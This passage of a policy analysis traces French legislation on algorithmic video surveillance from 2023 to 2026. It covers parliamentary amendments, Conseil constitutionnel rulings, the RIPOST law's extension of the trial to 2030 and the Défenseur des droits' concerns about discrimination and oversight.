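The Senate's clause on bias, which requires a risk-management system to prevent and correct bias or misuse, comes closest to Hédon's concerns. No source links it to her, and it was already in the text when Martin and her colleagues quoted her in March. The Défenseur des droits also had little visible part in the Assemblée's preparation of the bill, and is not listed among the people the rapporteur heard or those who sent written contributions. The rapporteur heard the CNIL's president and several of her staff, along with La Quadrature du Net, LDH and Amnesty International. The CNCDH's president sent a written contribution, and the CNCDH's *Surveillance vidéo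 de l'espace public* (2024) recalls that he told members of Parliament he was deeply concerned.

### The three rejected amendments

Amendment 538 would have changed "bias" to "discriminatory bias" in the clause on bias. The Assemblée rejected it, which probably made little legal difference, because "bias" already includes discriminatory bias and the extra word might even have narrowed the clause. But with the amendment, developers would have known which kind of bias to look for first.

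Losing amendment 720 mattered more. It would have required the people who receive alerts to be made particularly aware of discriminatory bias, especially bias based on skin colour or disability. The law requires training, but not on that subject. The sponsors weakened their case by referring to "these facial recognition technologies", which the bill prohibited. They cited Amnesty International on racist bias, but neither they nor the sponsors of amendment 538 mentioned the Défenseur.

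Only amendment 620 can therefore be traced to Hédon with certainty, because its explanatory statement says the request came directly from her. The amendment would have added the Défenseur to the recipients of the evaluation report, but the Assemblée rejected it too.

Hédon had asked for the evaluation report and a role in the follow-up. Both requests appeared in the amendment's explanatory statement, but its operative words covered only the report. That provision had also lost much of its value, because on 8 March, eight days before the date on the amendment, the law committee had voted to put the report online, where she could read it.

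A place in the follow-up would have let the Défenseur des droits ask, while the software was running, whether anyone was measuring errors for different groups of people. Data that an evaluation does not collect are hard to recover once it is over. Parliament gave that kind of access to two deputies and two senators, including one opposition member from each chamber, and arranged for the CNIL to receive information every three months. Through its non-voting seat on the CNIL, the institution could still follow the experiment indirectly.

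François-Noël Buffet, who now heads the Défenseur des droits, chaired the Senate's law committee when it amended the bill in January and the joint committee that met on 4 April (Assemblée nationale, 2023). Parliament could have given the institution a role at either stage. The Assemblée approved the final text on 11 April.

### Why the Conseil constitutionnel upheld the experiment

Left-wing and Green deputies referred the law to the court on 17 April. They argued that the experiment lasted too long, since the Games would end in September 2024, and that Parliament should have defined the detectable events itself. They also said that the software would inevitably process biometric data and that its criteria did not rule out discrimination.

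The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC* of 17 May 2023 accepted that VSA's systematic analysis of images can considerably increase the number and precision of the details extracted from them, although the software does not change how cameras collect images. The judges therefore required "particular safeguards", as they had for drones in 2021.

This time the judges found the safeguards sufficient. The law limited the software to events with particular risks, required a reasoned and time-limited authorisation for a defined area, and kept people in control throughout. The judges did not require the prefect to show that less intrusive means would fail, a condition they had added for drones in 2022. They may have thought it less necessary for software that analyses images the cameras already collect.

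The judges did not say whether analysing behaviour falls within the definition of biometric data. They held that the government must ensure the software can detect every event listed in its decree without biometric techniques or data. An event that fails this test cannot lawfully be listed, so opponents can still challenge individual entries, but the judges rejected their claim that the whole experiment is unlawful from the start.

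In its reasoning on privacy, the court noted that the law makes it possible to verify the objectivity of the criteria and the nature of the data, and requires a system to prevent and correct bias. It cited these safeguards as evidence of human control, then rejected the equality complaint without discussing it separately. The clause Canayer had added in the Senate thus helped the article pass the court's review.

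The judges attached one reservation. Under the law, a prefect "may" suspend or end an authorisation when the conditions for it no longer apply, but the court held that the prefect must end it immediately. Hédon does not raise this point in the passages quoted.

The court also said that if Parliament wanted to make the system permanent, it would have to act on the evaluation's findings, weighing the software's effectiveness in preventing disorder against its intrusion on privacy. The court could then examine the system's constitutionality again. The evaluation report, which Hédon had asked to receive, would therefore be central to any later decision.

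## The trial's results, its extensions to 2027 and 2030, and the June 2026 opinion

Prefects used the 2023 law well beyond the Olympic Games. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches among the events with VSA. One order, for the railway company SNCF, covered matches on 15 and 16 March 2025, two weeks before the trial was due to end. La Quadrature complains that the authorities interpret "risk" very broadly. The concerts are among its weaker examples, since gunmen attacked a Paris concert hall in 2015. But if every big match or show counts as particularly exposed, the law's condition excludes very little.

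An official committee, usually called the Vigouroux committee, evaluated the trial. According to La Quadrature, the committee criticised the technology's effectiveness and usefulness. La Quadrature opposes VSA on principle, so its summary deserves some caution.

The simplest measure of the software's usefulness is the share of its alerts that are useful. Suppose it reports 100 people on the ground in a month and 20 of them need help. The rate is 20%, and operators have checked 80 scenes unnecessarily. This rate leaves out the falls that the software missed, and it cannot reveal discrimination. It would be 20% whether the 80 false alerts were spread evenly across the public or 60 of them concerned homeless people asleep on the pavement. To detect discrimination, evaluators would have to record who set off each alert, or test the software on volunteers of different appearance and mobility.

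In 2023 Hédon was concerned about discrimination, but the later debates give little sign that anyone had measured it. One amendment in the Assemblée nationale warned that poorly audited algorithms could lead to unequal treatment in practice. It argued that Parliament could not extend VSA to general use without an evaluation, so its sponsors evidently did not think the existing reports had settled the matter.

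The Défenseur des droits cannot easily fill this gap from the complaints it receives. In her end-of-term review, Hédon expected nearly 200,000 complaints in 2026, twice as many as when she took office. But people flagged by the software are unlikely to complain about it, because they see at most an officer walking over and have no way of knowing why.

### Was the first trial too short?

Supporters of a longer trial had a reasonable case. The decree listing the detectable events appeared less than a year before the Paris Games, and the state still had to obtain, test and certify the software.

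Véronique Riotton, a rapporteur on the bill for the 2030 Winter Games, told the Assemblée nationale's law committee that experience in 2024 showed time had run short, and gave VSA as her first example. People she interviewed had tried to reassure her about the 2030 timetable by saying that security preparations for Paris had only sped up two years before the Games, but this did not fully satisfy her. She cited the Vigouroux committee and a separate review by two deputies, Éric Martineau and Stéphane Peu.

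This is a good argument for testing the software again at the same kinds of events, for longer and with better measurement, but a much weaker one for using it in new kinds of places. A longer trial would also settle little unless someone decides in advance what result would count as failure.

The national human rights commission took a stricter line on major events in general. In its October 2025 opinion, the CNCDH (2025) accepted that the terrorist threat to them was real but insisted that respect for rights was neither a secondary aim nor something to adjust as needed, and that any restriction must be necessary, suitable and proportionate. The doubts about effectiveness therefore matter legally as well as technically, since software that does not reliably detect danger is hard to call suitable for preventing it, however many safeguards surround it.

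### The extensions of 2025 and March 2026

Parliament first tried to extend the trial through an amendment to a bill on transport security. The Conseil constitutionnel struck out the extension on 24 April 2025, in decision 2025-878 DC, because an amendment must have at least an indirect link with the bill as first tabled and the judges found none. La Quadrature du Net (2025) pointed out that they ruled this way even though the trial would have applied partly to transport.

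The ruling was purely procedural, so Parliament could still pass the same extension in a more suitable bill. The ruling does not support objections based on privacy or discrimination.

By then the trial had already passed its end date of 31 March 2025. Parliament revived it in the law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Games, which extended it to 2027. Since the trial would still end before the Games, the extension only made sense as preparation or as a step towards another extension. The Assemblée nationale's law committee heard the CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, the morning after the chamber had debated the article. The committee's chair gave the growth of algorithmic video as one reason for inviting her.

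On 25 March, five days after the Winter Games law, the government tabled the RIPOST bill, whose name stands for "immediate responses" to disturbances of public order, security and tranquillity. Article 19 dealt with VSA. The Conseil d'État had given its opinion on the bill on 19 March, so ministers had prepared the bill before the renewed trial could produce any results.

### What the RIPOST law allows

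Article 19 became article 50 of the law. In the version the Sénat adopted in July 2026, the trial runs until 31 December 2030. Its sole aim is still to prevent terrorism or serious harm to people, but the software may now also analyse images from buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to those risks, and from their surroundings. The interior minister draws up the list of these places.

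La Quadrature describes the new authorisations as lasting up to three months and renewable indefinitely while the threat persists. That is correct for only one of the four cases:

| Where the software runs | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|
| Event venues, their surroundings and related transport | One month, renewable |
| Buildings and places permanently at risk | As long as the authorisation for the cameras themselves |
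| Buildings and places at risk because of exceptional circumstances | The expected length of the circumstances, up to three months, renewable |
| Drones | As long as the authorisation for the drone |

For permanently exposed places, the law goes further than La Quadrature suggests in its summary, because the prefect does not have to reconsider the software every month, or even every three months.

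The new text also adds "or events", with no adjective, to the sporting, recreational and cultural events covered in 2023, as long as they are at particular risk. A large political demonstration could arguably meet that condition. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale would have barred VSA from political, trade union and other protest gatherings, but the adopted article contains no such exclusion.

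One change strengthens a safeguard by requiring that an authorisation "must be suspended" when its conditions no longer apply. Parliament seems to have written much of the court's 2023 reservation into the law.

The law now allows the trial to run for more than seven and a half years, up from about 22 months in 2023. By calling each extension an experiment, Parliament has so far avoided the conditions the court set in 2023 for a permanent system. La Quadrature's complaint about a "strategy of small steps" is convincing on this point.

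### Hédon's opinion on the bill

Hédon had several chances to discuss the trial with deputies. At a hearing after the Paris Games, the Assemblée nationale's law committee asked her whether the event and its legal framework had affected public and individual freedoms. The Défenseur des droits' *Allocution de la Défenseure des droits* (2026) records that she returned on 20 May 2026 to present her annual report. That day, senators were debating article 19, which the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026) titles an extension and widening of the experiment.

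Hédon's opinion on the RIPOST bill is dated 16 June, and a summary went online on 22 June. The Senate had already completed its only reading on 26 May, so she addressed the deputies. Their law committee completed its version of the bill on 24 June.

*Projet de loi RIPOST* (2026), by the customs workers' union Solidaires Douanes, reprints the opinion's introduction and much of its section on customs checks. Hédon's general criticism was that the bill piled up security measures against unrelated problems, from unauthorised raves to laughing gas, when each needed its own policy. She also thought fixed fines and administrative measures would weaken people's right to have a judge hear their case.

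On surveillance, she named three measures:

- the extension of VSA to 2030, with a wider scope
- automatic number-plate readers for more types of offence
- drones in emergencies

She wrote that, taken with the rest of the bill, these could significantly infringe rights, so Parliament had to ensure that they were clear, necessary and proportionate. She quoted the Conseil d'État's warning about police powers that governments first justify by terrorism or exceptional circumstances and later make permanent or extend in stages. The Conseil was writing about police powers in general, but its description closely fits the history of VSA.

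The introduction demands that Parliament justify the measures. It does not ask deputies to delete article 19, and it proposes no specific safeguard.

Her objections to article 9, on customs zones, are much more specific. The article would let police search vehicles, bags and clothing, whatever the person's behaviour, to combat cross-border crime in areas home to about 25 million people. Police would not need a prosecutor's approval beforehand. The Senate's law committee had added a requirement for written instructions from a prosecutor, but the full chamber removed it.

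Hédon argued that such broad discretion invites discrimination, because her institution's work had shown officers relying largely on instinct and stereotypes when choosing whom to stop. She said she had sent the interior minister recommendations on discriminatory checks at the Italian border in April 2024 and had received no reply more than two years later.

### What Parliament kept

The Assemblée adopted the bill on 15 July by 366 votes to 182. The government's allies voted for it, as did the right and the far-right Rassemblement national. The left, including Peu's group, voted against. After a joint committee met, the Assemblée debated the final text on the evening of 21 July (Assemblée nationale, 2026).

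Parliament kept the VSA extension and expanded number-plate surveillance. According to La Quadrature, articles 44 and 45 of the law allow the authorities to store plate data for a year and consult past movements outside a judicial investigation. The July text also created a three-year trial in which police and gendarmerie intelligence units run software over up to four months of data to detect suspicious vehicle movements. The software may not use photographs of the occupants, and an alert cannot by itself justify a decision about anyone.

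The evaluation report on that trial must go to Parliament and the CNIL. It does not have to go to the Défenseur des droits, which was also not a required recipient for VSA in 2023, after deputies rejected amendment 620. The decree setting out the search criteria will remain secret, although the public will learn whether the CNIL's opinion was favourable.

Two other provisions come closer to positions Hédon had taken. Her introduction described private guards inspecting vehicles at every guarded site. The July text limits these inspections to major events, certain other venues and sensitive sites, unless the prefect authorises them elsewhere because of a serious threat. It also requires the driver's express consent. Private guards and road network staff may wear body cameras, but they cannot directly view their own recordings. In 2020, Hédon had wanted to keep the same rule for the police.

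Crediting her with either provision would require evidence from the debates. The rule on vehicle inspections is more likely to reflect her influence, because the text appears to have become narrower after she wrote.

At least one deputy used the opinion. In the written question *Garanties des libertés publiques dans le projet RIPOST*, Corbière (2026) cited Hédon's warning about disproportionate infringements and asked the interior minister what safeguards the government would offer. He mentioned drones and the end of systematic video recording in police custody, but not VSA. The question appeared on 14 July, the day before the vote, and written questions cannot amend a bill.

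The July text's custody measure provides for video surveillance "without recording", so the Défenseur's investigators would have no footage from that system if someone later complained of violence in a cell.

### The court's decision of August 2026

On 14 August the Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of the law and struck down several provisions, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The ruling, decision 2026-915 DC, left VSA in the law. La Quadrature's September account lists the 2030 end date and the wider range of places among the surviving measures. The law had been published in the *Journal officiel* by 1 September, when Banque des Territoires' *Rodéos, mortiers, protoxyde d’azote, rave parties… la loi Ripost est promulguée* (2026) reported that its main measures were intact.

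One of the defeats concerned a measure Hédon had mentioned, which made it easier for police officers and gendarmes to appear in case files and in court under a number instead of a name. The judges found the scope of the rules on pseudonyms too imprecise. Clarity was one of the three standards Hédon had asked Parliament to respect, but the court often applies that standard on its own.

On 19 August the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, said he had asked his staff to prepare new wording, according to Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026).

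### The attempt to legalise VSA in shops

Shops wanted similar software to detect theft. La Quadrature reports that the Conseil d'État and the CNIL had found existing systems illegal, but that shops kept installing them. Paul Midy, a deputy in the presidential camp, tabled a bill to give the systems a legal basis.

The rapporteur rewrote the bill in the law committee to include the safeguards of the 2023 law, according to his report for the Assemblée nationale. The new version allowed a trial until the end of 2031 "for the sole purpose of preventing theft" (Assemblée nationale, 2026). Even with the same safeguards, the bill would have made an important change in the purpose of the surveillance, from protecting people to protecting property.

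Élisa Martin, who had sponsored amendment 620, objected in the Assemblée nationale (2026) on 2 February that the bill used the term "automatic image analysis" for VSA. The Assemblée adopted the bill that month, but the bill then stalled. Midy put its contents into an amendment to the RIPOST bill, but the joint committee removed the amendment.

This was a clear setback for VSA's supporters. Hédon's June opinion cannot have been a response to Midy's amendment, because he tabled it to the version that came out of the law committee on 24 June, eight days after the opinion's date.

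### A new Défenseur

François-Noël Buffet took over from Hédon on 23 July, two days after the final debate on the RIPOST bill. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 85* (2026) shows that the law committee heard him and voted on his nomination on 15 July, the day the chamber adopted the bill.

Solidaires Douanes doubted that he would be as combative as Hédon. His past gives some grounds for concern, because he chaired the Senate's law committee while it worked on the global security and Olympic Games bills. But the same committee added the clause on algorithmic bias in 2023, and he does not need the government's favour to stay in office.

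He may soon have to take a position on VSA. In May 2026 one or more senators tabled the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026), a separate bill to bring VSA into general use. The bill went to his former committee.
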